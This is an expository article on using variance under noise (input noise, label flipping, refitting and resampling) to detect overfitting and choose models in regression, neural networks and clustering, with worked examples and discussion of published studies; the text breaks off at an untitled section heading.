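# Variance under noise as a test for overfitting and brittle behaviour in learned models

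## What variance under noise measures

A model overfits when it fits accidents of its training data, so that its error on new data is higher than its training error suggests. The accidents can be measurement errors, wrong labels, or coincidences that would not recur in a second sample. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) explains that a model that is too limited misses structure in the data, while one that is too complex also fits the noise. Both predict badly on new data.

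The direct way to detect overfitting is to test the model on new data. When new data are scarce, an indirect way is to slightly disturb the input, the training data or the model's internal numbers and measure how much the output varies. A prediction based on chance patterns should change more easily than one based on a real regularity. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use such measurements to choose between models, detect overfitting and flag brittle behaviour, which is behaviour that changes when something irrelevant to the task is disturbed.

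### Bias, variance and irreducible noise

The word "variance" comes from a standard way of splitting up prediction error. Suppose that the quantity to predict is y = f\*(x) + ε. Here x is the input, f\* is the true relationship, and ε is a random error with mean zero and variance σ² that no model can predict. A learning procedure takes a training set and returns a fitted function f̂. Another training set from the same source would have given a somewhat different f̂. Write f̄(x) for the average prediction at x over all the training sets that could have turned up. The error on a new observation then has three pieces:

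y − f̂(x) = [f\*(x) − f̄(x)] + [f̄(x) − f̂(x)] + ε

Now square this and average over training sets and over ε. The first bracket is a fixed number. The second averages to zero, by the definition of f̄. The error ε also averages to zero, and it is independent of the training set because the observation is new. So all the cross terms vanish, which leaves the formula that Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, gives:

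expected squared error = bias² + variance + σ²

Bias is the part of the error that remains after averaging the predictions over all draws of the training set. Variance is the part caused by predictions differing between draws. The last term, σ², is irreducible.

This holds only if the observation is new. Ghojogh and Crowley (2019), in *The Theory Behind Overfitting, Cross Validation, Regularization, Bagging, and Boosting*, show that for an observation in the training set, one cross term remains because the observation's ε has already influenced the fit. Training error is then too low, by an amount that grows with how closely the prediction follows its own label. They illustrate this by moving a single training point. A straight line fitted to many points hardly shifts, while a curve that passes through every point moves with that point.

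A nearest-neighbour method, for example, predicts y at x by averaging the labels of the k training examples closest to x. If the inputs stay fixed and only the labels change from draw to draw, its variance is σ²/k. For a simulation by Curth with 100 training examples and σ = 5, this gives 25 for k = 1, 2.5 for k = 10 and 0.25 for k = 100. At k = 100, however, the method predicts the mean of the training labels for every input, and nearly all of its remaining avoidable error is bias.

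Textbooks often add that bias falls and variance rises as a model becomes more complex, but this tendency has exceptions. On new inputs in the same simulation, k = 1 was the most complex setting but did not have the lowest bias, and between k = 1 and k = 10 the simpler settings had both lower bias and lower variance. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, found another exception in image classifiers. They split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, into two halves, trained a network on each half, and compared the two networks' outputs, using three random splits at each network size. As the networks grew wider, variance first rose and then fell, while bias fell throughout. The number of parameters in a model is therefore a poor guide to its variance, which has to be measured.

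### Substitutes for a fresh training set

Measuring variance properly requires many training sets from the same source, but usually only one is available. In *Optimization Variance*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021) explain why the obvious remedies are imperfect. Splitting the data gives the variance of a model trained on fewer examples than the model of interest. Bootstrapping, which draws a new set of the same size from the original with replacement, gives training sets whose distribution differs from that of the original. Both remedies also require training the model several times, which almost no one who might want the answer can do for a large language model.

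So practitioners disturb whatever they can reach. Five kinds of disturbance account for most of the practice:

- Noise in the training data, with refitting. The tester adds random errors to the labels or inputs, fits the model again and compares.
- Noise in the input of a fixed model. The tester adds small random numbers to, say, the pixels of an image and records how far the output moves.
- Noise in the weights of a fixed model, the weights being the numbers that training adjusts.
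- Reworded prompts. The tester puts the same question to a language model in different words.
- Repeated sampled answers. A language model normally picks its words at random from a list of probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers, and the tester measures how far they disagree.

One version of the test, Perturbed Model Validation, appears in *Measuring Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks using Adversarial Perturbations and Label Noise* (2022). The tester adds noise to the training data at several levels, retrains the model at each level, fits a straight line to the resulting accuracies and measures the line's slope. The method needs no held-out data. Unexpectedly, a flat line is suspicious, because a model flexible enough to fit the injected errors keeps its accuracy on the noisy training set.

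The other four keep the trained model fixed, so they measure a different quantity. The variance in the error formula measures how much the output at a given input would differ if the function had been learned from other data, whereas variance under input noise measures how much the output of one learned function changes between neighbouring inputs. The algebra above does not justify substituting one for the other.

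At a given point in training, Zhang and colleagues draw several random batches of training examples, compute the weight update each batch would produce, and apply each update separately to the same network. They then measure the spread of the resulting logits (a classifier's raw scores before they become probabilities) relative to the size of the logits. Because the batch varies, the disturbance at least resembles a new draw of data, though a single update is a much smaller change than a whole new training set. The measure, computed from 1,000 training examples, generally followed test accuracy through training, including sudden spikes in some small networks. That is encouraging, but it is a correlation seen in image classifiers of modest size.

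### How much variance small noise produces

For noise in the input there is a simple formula. Take a function f with several inputs and one output. Add to the input x a random vector ξ whose components are independent, each with mean zero and variance s². If the noise is small, the function is close to a straight line over the range that the noise covers:

f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ξ₁·∂f/∂x₁ + ξ₂·∂f/∂x₂ + …

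The term f(x) does not vary. Each remaining term contributes s² times a squared slope, and because the components are independent the contributions simply add up:

output variance ≈ s² × [(∂f/∂x₁)² + (∂f/∂x₂)² + …] = s² × |∇f(x)|²

The gradient ∇f(x) is the list of slopes in all input directions, and |∇f(x)|² is its squared length. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) derive the same result for a network with many outputs, summing the squared slopes of every output with respect to every input. A small-noise test therefore measures steepness without computing the gradient, and it needs no labels.

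The size of the noise matters because two functions can have similar values but very different slopes. For example, f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x) never differ by more than 0.1. But the slope of f is 1 everywhere, while the slope of g is 1 + 5 cos(50x), which ranges from −4 to 6.

With noise of standard deviation 0.001, the output variance of f is 0.000001. The output variance of g depends on the input and can reach 0.000036, 36 times as much. The slope of g is zero at two points in every ripple, and a tester who chose one of those inputs would find almost no variance. Averaged over many inputs, the variance of g is about 13.5 times that of f.

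With noise of standard deviation 1, the variance of f is 1 and that of g is about 1.005. The ripple repeats every 0.126 units, so noise of this size spans many ripples, and the ripple adds only the variance of a sine wave of height 0.1, which is 0.005. The small-noise formula would have given 36 at the steepest points, so it no longer holds. A tester who drew fresh noise for each function would need several hundred thousand draws to tell them apart with any confidence.

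The size of the noise therefore determines what the test can detect, and the right size depends on the application. If an error of 0.1 is harmless, the large noise is appropriate, because under it the two functions are practically the same. If the application depends on small differences between inputs, the small noise is appropriate. The range of inputs also affects the result. Novak and colleagues compare x³ sin(x) with x. The first function looks far more complicated, but it is nearly constant at zero for inputs between −0.01 and 0.01, so a noise test confined to that range would show it varying less than x.

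Noise can also be added during training, which is easy to confuse with a noise test, where the finished model is left unchanged. Bishop proved that, for squared error, training with small input noise acts as a penalty on steep functions, with a strength proportional to the variance of the noise. A model trained this way is likely to vary little under input noise, so low variance in a noise test is weaker evidence of anything else about the model.

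### From high variance to overfitting

The inference examined here is that a model whose output varies a lot under noise has probably fitted accidents of its training data, and so will do worse on new data than its training error suggests. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020) give one of the strongest statements of it in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, calling sensitivity to input noise "a strong indicator of overfitting".

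They also try to supply the missing link between the two kinds of variance. Under strong assumptions about how weights, inputs and noise are distributed, they find that the variance term of the error is roughly proportional to

(output variance under noise) × (size of the input)² / (size of the noise)²

They themselves call the approximation crude. In their definition, the starting weights and the random course of training vary, but the training set stays the same. The approximation, if one accepts it, therefore links noise in the input to disagreement between training runs. Another step is needed to link it to disagreement between models trained on different data sets.

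They then estimate total error from variance alone, dropping the bias term because their networks have almost no error on the training data. This is reasonable for the networks they compare, but it is also the weakest step in the inference, because a constant function has zero variance under noise and can still have a large error.

A function that returns 7 for every input has zero variance under any input noise, but it may be useless. All of its error is bias, which variance does not measure. Selecting the model with the lowest noise variance would therefore always favour a constant function. The usual defence is to compare only models that fit the training data well, which excludes constant functions whenever the target depends on the input.

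The defence is incomplete, as the nearest-neighbour method with k = 1 shows. It reproduces every training label exactly, errors included, so no measure of training error will exclude it. It also passes the small-noise test, because its prediction changes only at boundaries where the nearest neighbour changes, and at almost every input, sufficiently small noise produces zero variance.

The other gap is that a steep function may be correct, because some tasks require one. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) give the example of arithmetic, where changing one digit of the question should change the answer. Their experiments use simpler functions that turn a string of 0s and 1s into a single bit. For these functions, the counterpart of steepness is sensitivity, which is the sum, over all positions in the string, of the probability that flipping the bit at that position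 changes the output. If noise flips each bit with probability p, the output changes with probability at most p times the sensitivity. A constant function has sensitivity 0. The parity of four chosen bits (whether the number of 1s among them is odd) has sensitivity 4, since flipping any of the four always changes the answer. When noise flips 1% of bits, the parity changes about 3.9% of the time, so a model that has learned it correctly will show the same variation.

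The same experiments show what can go wrong when a learner favours less sensitive functions. Peters and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on strings with randomly flipped bits but kept the labels of the clean strings. The networks learned parities, but they typically failed to learn functions picked at random, even while scoring close to the best possible accuracy on fresh *noisy* strings. The proposed explanation is that the best guess from a noisy string is often a less sensitive function than the true one, and that transformers favour less sensitive functions anyway. In the extreme case, where the flips destroy all the information in the string, the best guess is a constant. The result is recent evidence that a model can be wrong because it is less sensitive than the true function, though these are toy functions and how far the result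 carries over to ordinary text is an open question.

Image classifiers also fail in this direction. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found deep networks too sensitive to changes irrelevant to the task and too insensitive to many relevant ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels, and classifiers built to resist small changes still labelled it a 3. One of the models they attacked came with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no pixel change below a stated size could alter its correct answer. On images they altered by hand within that size, the model's labels matched those of human labellers 12% of the time. The result shows that a guarantee of stability can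 guarantee a wrong answer when a change alters what the image depicts. It does not show that random-noise tests usually mislead, because people chose these changes deliberately and random noise would seldom produce them.

Novak and colleagues say that the link between low sensitivity and good performance depends on an assumption about natural images, that small disturbances seldom change the right classification. They warn against applying the link to tasks such as weather forecasting, where the assumption may not hold. A tester therefore has to know in advance which input changes should affect the output. This knowledge is hard to obtain. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure that always places inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

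## Regression models: adding noise to the training data and refitting

Adding noise to the training targets instead of the inputs mostly removes the need to know which changes should affect the output, because a model should not learn random errors added to the targets. Statisticians were using this method to choose between regression models by the early 1990s. Breiman (1992), in *The Little Bootstrap and other Methods for Dimensionality Selection in Regression*, notes that when there are many possible predictors, an equation using only a few usually predicts better than a least-squares fit on all of them. Training error cannot be used to decide how many to keep, because adding a predictor to a least-squares fit never increases the error.

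### The covariance formula

Take n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with targets yᵢ = f\*(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where the errors have variance σ². Now imagine measuring the targets a second time at the same inputs, which gives new targets yᵢ′ with fresh errors. The fitted value f̂(xᵢ) is equally far from the truth f\*(xᵢ) in both cases. The only difference is that the old error εᵢ helped to determine f̂(xᵢ) and the new one did not. Expanding the two squares gives

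expected (yᵢ′ − f̂(xᵢ))² = σ² + expected (f\*(xᵢ) − f̂(xᵢ))²

expected (yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))² = σ² + expected (f\*(xᵢ) − f̂(xᵢ))² − 2·Cov(yᵢ, f̂(xᵢ))

Subtracting the second line from the first and averaging over the n inputs gives the formula behind all the methods in this family:

expected error on new targets = expected training error + (2/n) × [Cov(y₁, f̂(x₁)) + … + Cov(yₙ, f̂(xₙ))]

Each covariance measures how strongly a fitted value moves with its own target. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, credit the result to papers by Efron from 1986 and 2004 and note that it requires no assumptions about the fitting procedure. The sum of the covariances divided by σ² is the model's effective degrees of freedom. For least squares with p parameters, this equals p if no predictor is a linear combination of the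 others, so the correction is 2σ²p/n.

Suppose n = 20 and σ² = 1, so each parameter adds 0.10 to the corrected error. A model with 4 parameters and a training error of 0.90 has a corrected error of 0.90 + 0.40 = 1.30. A model with 10 parameters and a training error of 0.70 has a corrected error of 0.70 + 1.00 = 1.70, so the smaller model is preferred despite its higher training error.

If the larger model contains the smaller one, six extra parameters with no real connection to the target would lower the training error by 6/20 = 0.30 on average, just by fitting random errors in the data. Here the six extra parameters lowered it by only 0.20, and they needed to lower it by 0.60 to justify including them.

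The choice between the two models depends on σ², which the analyst usually has to estimate. With the same training errors, the larger model would be preferred if σ² were below one third.

### Estimating the covariances by refitting

Counting parameters doesn't work when the same data were used to choose the predictors. Suppose an analyst tries ten predictors, all unrelated to the target and uncorrelated with one another, and keeps whichever fits best. The final equation has one parameter, but because the analyst has picked the predictor that happens to match the errors best, the degrees of freedom come to about 3.8 if the errors are normally distributed. In the example with 20 observations, the right correction is therefore 0.38, not the 0.10 given by the parameter count.

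Breiman's little bootstrap estimates the degrees of freedom by experiment:

1. Add a random number δᵢ with mean zero and variance τ² to each target yᵢ, and leave the inputs alone.
2. Run the whole fitting procedure again, including any search over predictors.
3. Multiply each δᵢ by the new fitted value at xᵢ and add up the products.
4. Repeat many times, average the sums and divide by τ².

We cannot directly observe how closely the fit followed the original errors εᵢ, because they are unknown. We can measure how closely it follows the added noise δᵢ, which is known, and a procedure that fits one kind of random error will also fit the other. Multiplying this measurement by 2σ²/n gives the amount to add to the training error.

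For ordinary least squares, the experiment only confirms the parameter count. Each fitted value is a weighted sum of all the targets. The contributions of the other targets' noise average out, and the weights that the fitted values place on their own targets add up to p, the number of parameters. The experiment would therefore give about 4 and 10 for the two models above. If the fitting procedure also searches over predictors, the result is larger than the parameter count, because the added noise sometimes changes which predictor is selected.

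Ye's *On Measuring and Correcting the Effects of Data Mining and Model Selection* (1998) uses nearly the same experiment to calculate generalised degrees of freedom. Ye also adds noise to the targets and refits, but then, for each observation, fits a straight line to the fitted values as a function of the noise added to its target. The slope measures how much the fitted value changes with the target, and the sum of the slopes is the generalised degrees of freedom. The model doesn't need to have countable parameters, so the method works equally well for a regression tree or a procedure with several stages of selection.

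Efron's *The Estimation of Prediction Error* (2004) addresses the same problem with covariance penalties. The analyst can simulate complete new sets of targets from an assumed model, instead of slightly disturbing the observed targets, then refit to each set and compute the covariances directly. Efron showed that such penalties are more accurate than cross-validation (repeatedly fitting to part of the data and testing on the rest) if the assumed model is believable, which is a substantial condition.

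The degrees of freedom can sometimes be estimated without adding noise. If the errors are normal and the fitted values change smoothly with the targets, the degrees of freedom equal the expected sum of the derivatives ∂f̂(xᵢ)/∂yᵢ, a result by Stein that Patil and colleagues describe. When these derivatives are hard to compute, adding noise and refitting can approximate their sum numerically.

A search over predictors does not change smoothly, however, so the size of the noise matters. If τ is tiny, the winning predictor hardly ever changes, and in the ten-predictor example the experiment would return about 1 for almost every data set. If τ is large, the experiment describes a data set much noisier than the real one. No value of τ avoids both problems.

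In *Better Subset Regression Using the Nonnegative Garrote* (1995), Breiman calls a procedure stable if small changes in the data do not drastically change the equations it produces. By this standard, choosing a subset of predictors is unstable, while ridge regression, which keeps every predictor and shrinks all the coefficients towards zero, is very stable. His simulations illustrate how instability affects prediction error.

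### Why all interpolating models get the same penalty

An interpolating model fits every training example exactly, so f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ. Each covariance is then σ², the degrees of freedom are n, and the penalty is 2σ². Since the training error is zero, the corrected error of every interpolating model is 2σ². In the example with σ² = 1, a gentle curve through all 20 points and a curve that swings wildly between them both have a corrected error of 2.00. More careful refitting does not distinguish them, because both curves fit any added noise exactly.

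The algebra is correct. At a training input, the model predicts the training target, and a new target differs from that one by two independent errors, each with variance σ², so 2σ² correctly estimates both curves' error on new targets at the same inputs. Patil and colleagues make this point before arguing that the classical degrees of freedom fail as a general measure of complexity.

Curth traces the problem to the choice of test inputs. Much of classical statistics concerns fixed inputs, where only the targets vary between training and testing. Breiman's 1992 paper makes this restriction explicit in its full title, which ends with "X-Fixed Prediction Error". A model in use is generally given new inputs too, and its predictions for them depend on how it behaves between the training points.

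Error at the training inputs can behave very differently from error at new inputs. Curth fitted linear regressions to 100 training examples while increasing the number of features, of which only 50 were relevant. At the training inputs, error followed a U-shape and then stayed constant once there were enough features to fit every example exactly. At new inputs, error fell again beyond that point, a pattern known as double descent.

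Patil and colleagues ran a similar experiment with up to 300 features and found that the best model on new inputs had more features than training examples. That model had 100 classical degrees of freedom, as did every other interpolating model in the experiment. In principle, as the training set grows, some interpolating models can approach the lowest possible error on new inputs while their error at the training inputs stays above it by σ², the variance of the noise.

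A model can do this by bending sharply to hit each training point and staying smooth elsewhere. Curth borrows the term "spiked-smooth" for such models. The little bootstrap measures movement only at the training inputs, where the spikes are.

Breiman and Spector (1992) had already reported "startling differences" between fixed and random inputs. With random inputs, they found that methods without resampling, such as Mallows's Cp (in effect the covariance penalty with a plain parameter count), were highly biased when used to choose between sets of predictors. Cross-validation and the bootstrap did best, and cross-validation worked better when it left out a fifth of the data at a time rather than one example.

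One possible fix is to measure how strongly predictions at *new* inputs depend on the training targets, which requires new inputs but no new targets. Curth reports that she and her co-authors have used such measures for linear regression, random forests and neural networks. She also reports that interpolating models that predict well use substantially fewer effective parameters at new inputs than at training inputs. This is an improvement, but Patil and colleagues object that earlier proposals of this type account for variance but not bias.

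Their own measure includes both. It is the number of features an ordinary least-squares model would need to show the same gap between training error and error on new inputs. This gives every interpolating model a meaningful number. But calculating it requires an estimate of error on new inputs, which the little bootstrap was supposed to provide. The measure can help explain why a model predicts well, but it does not remove the need for test data.

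The distinction also causes problems in theoretical work. In *Memorizing without overfitting*, Rocks and Mehta (2020) argue that some studies of bias and variance fail to reproduce even the classical trade-off in small models because they hold the training inputs fixed but not the test inputs. When Rocks and Mehta redrew both, variance grew without limit as the models approached the point of fitting every training example exactly. Beyond that point, bias and variance both fell in a simple two-layer network, but in plain linear regression variance fell and bias rose.

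### What new inputs do to nearest-neighbour models

The nearest-neighbour method shows that the formula can also be too lenient. At a training input, the method predicts the average of k targets, including the input's own. The covariance is therefore σ²/k and the penalty is 2σ²/k. In Curth's simulation with σ = 5, the penalties are 50 for k = 1, 5 for k = 10 and 0.5 for k = 100.

At the training inputs, the textbook trade-off between bias and variance holds. With k = 1 the method has no bias, because the nearest neighbour of a training example is the example itself. As k increases, the average includes more distant examples, so bias tends to rise while variance falls.

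With k = 1, the prediction for a new input copies the target of a training example some distance away, which causes a bias that does not exist at the training inputs. Curth splits the bias into two parts. The first comes from the mismatch between the new input and the average of its neighbours' inputs, and the second from averaging a curved function as though it were straight. Using more neighbours can reduce the first part but tends to increase the second. In the simulations the first part was larger by orders of magnitude, so moving from k = 1 towards k = 10 lowered bias as well as variance.

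For k = 1, the covariance formula gives an error of 50. The error on new inputs is the sum of the variance (25), the irreducible error (25) and the squared bias, so the formula is too low by the squared bias.

The omission is clearest when the targets contain no noise. The penalty is then zero for every k, and k = 1 fits the training data perfectly, but an intermediate k still predicts best on new inputs. Rocks and Mehta derive a related result for their own models, which can overfit noise-free targets by treating part of the signal as noise. A method that measures only how a fit responds to random errors in the targets will not detect this kind of overfitting.

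Some applications do involve the old inputs. Curth mentions designed experiments, data recorded so coarsely that different individuals share an input, and methods for estimating causal effects that evaluate a fitted model at its own training points. In these cases the covariance formula measures the relevant quantity, and interpolating noisy targets is harmful.

### Flipping labels instead of adding numbers

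In classification the target is a category, so the natural way to add noise is to replace some labels with wrong ones. *Perturbed Model Validation* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea in its method of the same name. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues of *Optimization Variance*.) The method retrains the model at several noise levels, and its score is the slope described earlier, which is how steeply accuracy on the altered training set falls as the number of flipped labels grows.

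Suppose a two-class model has accuracy a on the original labels, and retraining on altered labels leaves its predictions unchanged. If a share r of the labels is flipped at random, the model's expected accuracy on the altered set is a − r(2a − 1), so the expected slope has size 2a − 1. A perfect model that ignores the flips scores 1. A model that guesses at random scores 0, and so does a model that memorises every label, including the flipped ones. A low score is therefore a warning, but it can come from either overfitting or underfitting.

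The 2019 experiments used four real and three artificial data sets. A decision tree with no depth limit scored exactly 0, as it should if it memorises everything. On artificial data that a straight line could separate, the method gave a linear classifier a high score, while cross-validation gave almost all the classifiers similar scores.

The result for a small neural network is harder to interpret. The score peaked at 40 neurons and kept falling between 200 and 600, although test accuracy stayed level over that range. Zhang and colleagues took this to mean that their score may detect overfitting better than test error does. It could equally mean that the score penalises capacity that does not harm predictions.

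Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2023), in *Model Validation Using Mutated Training Labels*, later revised the method and renamed it Mutation Validation. It uses a single noise level, normally η = 0.2, and combines three accuracies:

m = (1 − 2η) × A + B − C + η

Here A is the accuracy of the model trained on altered labels, measured against the original labels, and C is the same model's accuracy against the altered labels. B is the accuracy of the model trained on the original labels, measured against those labels. With η = 0.2, a perfect model that ignores the alterations scores 0.6 × 1 + 1 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. A model that memorises all its training labels has A = 0.8, B = 1 and C = 1, and scores 0.68. Random guessing between two equally common classes scores 0.5.

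On artificial data in three shapes, with and without added noise, 92% of the models that Mutation Validation recommended were correct, compared with 53% for cross-validation and 55% for test accuracy on 2,000 new points. A model counted as correct if its decision boundary had the right shape, as judged by eye and from general knowledge of the classifiers, so these percentages don't measure how well the recommended models predict. On noise-free circular data, for example, a decision tree with a boxy boundary had a test accuracy of 1.00 but a Mutation Validation score of only 0.69, almost the value for a memoriser. Ties also count against the other two methods, because a method that gives several models the same high score recommends all of them.

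The 2023 paper argues that high test accuracy with a low score suggests that a simpler model would predict about as well and be less vulnerable to wrong labels. It presents the method as a complement to held-out testing.

Mutation Validation's recommendations varied little between runs. Over ten runs on each of five small data sets, the average variance of the recommended tree depth was 0.2, compared with 4.0 for cross-validation. But consistent recommendations can still be inaccurate. An experiment on CIFAR-10 tested dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to limit overfitting. Selecting by Mutation Validation gave a dropout rate of 0.4 in all ten runs, while selecting by validation accuracy or test accuracy gave 0.2 in all ten.

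In *Empirical Comparison between Cross-Validation and Mutation-Validation in Model Selection*, Yu, Hamdan and colleagues (2023) ran the more relevant check by comparing how well the models selected by each method predicted new data. They used 12 two-class data sets that Zhang and colleagues had not used, with decision trees, two kinds of polynomial classifier and small neural networks. They treated scores within 0.025 of each other as equal. For all but the neural networks, the probability that the two methods' choices were practically equivalent was above 90% on most of the data sets. Mutation Validation tended to choose simpler models, most clearly shallower trees, and took less time than cross-validation with five or ten splits.

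Mutation Validation did less well on brain-imaging data. The task was to predict sex at birth from up to 4,950 measures of how activity in pairs of brain regions varied together, in three groups of 158, 186 and 764 people. As the number of measures increased, cross-validation began to outperform Mutation Validation in several comparisons. In some of these, Mutation Validation seemed to select models that were too simple, and its selections could be erratic on the two small groups. For one classifier on the group of 186 people, it even selected more complex models as the number of measures grew, and did worse. The method looks reasonable as a quick first check when there are many examples relative to features, but risky otherwise.

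### Networks that can fit any labels

Label flipping is most likely to fail on deep networks, which Yu and colleagues left to future work. As Rocks and Mehta note, common image networks can fit a training set with randomised labels almost perfectly. A network trained until it fits the flipped labels this closely will score about 0 on Perturbed Model Validation, however well it would have predicted after training on clean labels. This is the same interpolation problem as before, with flipped labels instead of added numerical noise.

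*Measuring Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks using Adversarial Perturbations and Label Noise*, by Pavlitskaya, Oswald and Zöllner, provides a direct test. They trained 16 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, eight each of two standard designs, VGG and ResNet. Within each design they varied the number of parameters, the size of the training set (45,000 or 5,000 images) and regularisation (training techniques that discourage overfitting). They then changed between 0% and 50% of the labels and retrained each network from scratch at each noise level.

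Their benchmark for overfitting was the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on a held-out validation set. They also tried a variant, Perturbed Training Validation, which trains on the altered labels but measures accuracy against the original ones. In this variant, a steep fall in accuracy as more labels are altered is a sign of overfitting, because a network that memorises the altered labels loses one percentage point of accuracy for each percentage point of labels altered, while a network that ignores the alterations loses none.

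The VGG results show how the measures compare. The last column gives the largest drop in accuracy between neighbouring disturbance strengths when the researchers shifted and rotated the training images without retraining.

| VGG network | Training images | Gap (percentage points) | Slope, altered labels (high should be good) | Slope, original labels (low should be good) | Largest drop, shifts and rotations (low should be good) |
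|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, regularised | 45,000 | 7 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Large, regularised | 45,000 | 10 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Large, unregularised | 45,000 | 23 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Small, unregularised | 45,000 | 29 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Small, regularised | 5,000 | 31 | 1.08 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Large, regularised | 5,000 | 42 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| Small, unregularised | 5,000 | 46 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
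| Large, unregularised | 5,000 | 54 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Perturbed Model Validation separates the two best-fitted networks from the two worst, but the networks in between don't follow the obvious separation the paper describes between networks with and without overfitting. The best score, 1.42, belongs to a network with a gap of 23 points. Two networks trained on only 5,000 images have gaps of 31 and 42 points and score about as well as the two best-fitted ones.

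The score of 1.42 is also too high to indicate resistance to wrong labels. A network that kept its original predictions would lose at most one percentage point of accuracy for each 1% of labels altered. A steeper fall means that retraining on altered labels damaged the fit in some other way, most likely because training failed at some noise levels.

The method also does not distinguish well between models with low scores. Three unregularised networks score between 0.00 and 0.04, although their validation accuracies are 71%, 54% and 46%. The covariance formula has the same weakness for all interpolating models.

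It did somewhat better on the ResNets, where the three networks with the smallest gaps had the three highest scores. But a ResNet with a gap of 49 points still scored higher (0.45) than one with a gap of 17 points (0.13).

Measuring accuracy against the original labels does not solve the problem. This variant correctly identifies the best VGG network but gives the second-best the worst score of all eight, even though the paper's text lists that network among the best by this measure. Altering labels shows how a training procedure copes with wrong labels, which depends heavily on regularisation and training time. These results suggest that how a procedure copes with wrong labels is too loosely related to whether it has overfitted clean ones to be useful for ranking networks.

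Shifting and rotating the images separated the networks most clearly, and both well-fitted VGG networks had much smaller drops than the other six. For each network, Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried many shifts and rotations to find damaging ones. Random pixel noise worked much less well as a test. The best-fitted VGG network had the largest drop of the eight under this noise, so a tester relying on it would have rejected the best model in the group.

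## Clustering: choosing the number of groups by repeated sampling

Clustering means sorting data points into groups when nobody has labelled them. For example, biologists cluster tumour samples by gene activity to look for unknown types of cancer. Most clustering algorithms require the user to choose the number of groups, k. Choosing k is harder than choosing predictors for a regression, because there are no targets to add noise to and no test error to check the result against.

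The most studied algorithm, k-means, places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, and tries to minimise the average squared distance between points and their centres. Minimising this average does not help to choose k, because an extra centre never increases the lowest achievable value, just as adding a parameter to a regression model never increases its lowest achievable training error.

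A popular alternative is to redraw the data many times and choose the number of groups, k, for which the grouping changes least. If k is too large, the algorithm has to split a real group, and if k is too small, it has to merge some. Which groups it splits or merges may depend on accidents of the sample. Von Luxburg (2010) points out in *Clustering Stability* that the method is appealing partly because the analyst never has to define a good cluster.

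### The procedure

1. Make many altered versions of the data, usually by drawing random subsamples, sometimes by adding noise to the points.
2. Cluster each version into k groups.
3. Measure how much the groupings disagree, pair by pair, and average the results.
4. Repeat for every k under consideration and choose the one with the least disagreement, after correcting for the effect of k itself.

As in the regression methods, the size of the disturbance matters. Very small subsamples or very large noise can destroy the groups, while a tiny disturbance makes every k look stable. Von Luxburg notes that this trade-off is hard to quantify in practice.

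Measuring disagreement takes some care because the group numbers are arbitrary, so group 1 in one run may be group 2 in the next. One common measure tries every way π of renumbering the groups and keeps the best match:

d(C, C′) = minimum over π of (1/n) × (number of points xᵢ with C(xᵢ) ≠ π(C′(xᵢ)))

Suppose one run assigns five points to groups 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and another assigns them to 2, 2, 1, 1, 1. The labels differ at four points, but after swapping labels 1 and 2 in the second run, they differ only at the third point. The disagreement is therefore 1/5.

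Lange, Braun and colleagues (2002), in *Stability-Based Model Selection*, use this measure on two halves of the data that share no points, because shared points would make the groupings look more alike. They cluster each half, use the first grouping to predict groups for the points in the second half (with k-means, by assigning each point to the nearest centre), and compare the predictions with the second grouping.

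Raw scores for different k are not directly comparable. Some renumbering always matches at least 1/k of the points, so the disagreement cannot exceed 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for k = 2 and 0.9 for k = 10. Random labels come close to this limit when there are many points. A raw score of 0.30 at k = 2 is 60% of the random level, while 0.36 at k = 10 is 40% of it, so the grouping with the higher raw score is more stable. Lange and colleagues correct for this by dividing each score by the score of random labels, while other methods divide by the score on artificial data without groups. Von Luxburg says that in her experience normalisation often makes no difference, though she had not studied this thoroughly.

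### Results on artificial and biological data

Ben-Hur, Elisseeff and Guyon (2002), in *A stability based method for discovering structure in clustered data*, clustered 100 pairs of overlapping subsamples for each number of clusters k and compared the results on the points that both subsamples contained. They looked at the whole distribution of similarities and chose the largest k for which most pairs still agreed closely.

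This rule differs from choosing the most stable k, as their first example shows. The data came from four round clouds of points. At k = 2, almost every run separated the upper two clouds from the lower two, so the similarities were concentrated at 1. They were still high at k = 3 and k = 4, then spread out for larger k. The rule therefore selects 4, the largest stable k and the correct number of clouds, even though k = 2 was the most stable.

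On points scattered evenly through a cube, no k stood out, and the method correctly found no groups. Only one of the six other methods in the comparison did the same. On 208 yeast genes from five functional classes, the method found five groups, but this match is partly luck, because one group contained a single gene and another combined two of the classes.

Lange and colleagues tested their version on 72 leukaemia samples. It selected three groups, and 66 of the samples fell into the group corresponding to their known subtype. They also tried data shaped like three rings. An algorithm designed for such shapes was most stable at k = 3, while k-means, which cannot represent rings, was considerably less stable. Stability can therefore help choose the algorithm as well as k.

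*Stability-Based Validation of Clustering Solutions* (2004), a later paper from the same group, interprets the score as a classification error on a second sample. Because the labels come from the clustering algorithm itself, a low error shows that the grouping is reproducible, but not that k is right.

### A wrong number of groups can be perfectly stable

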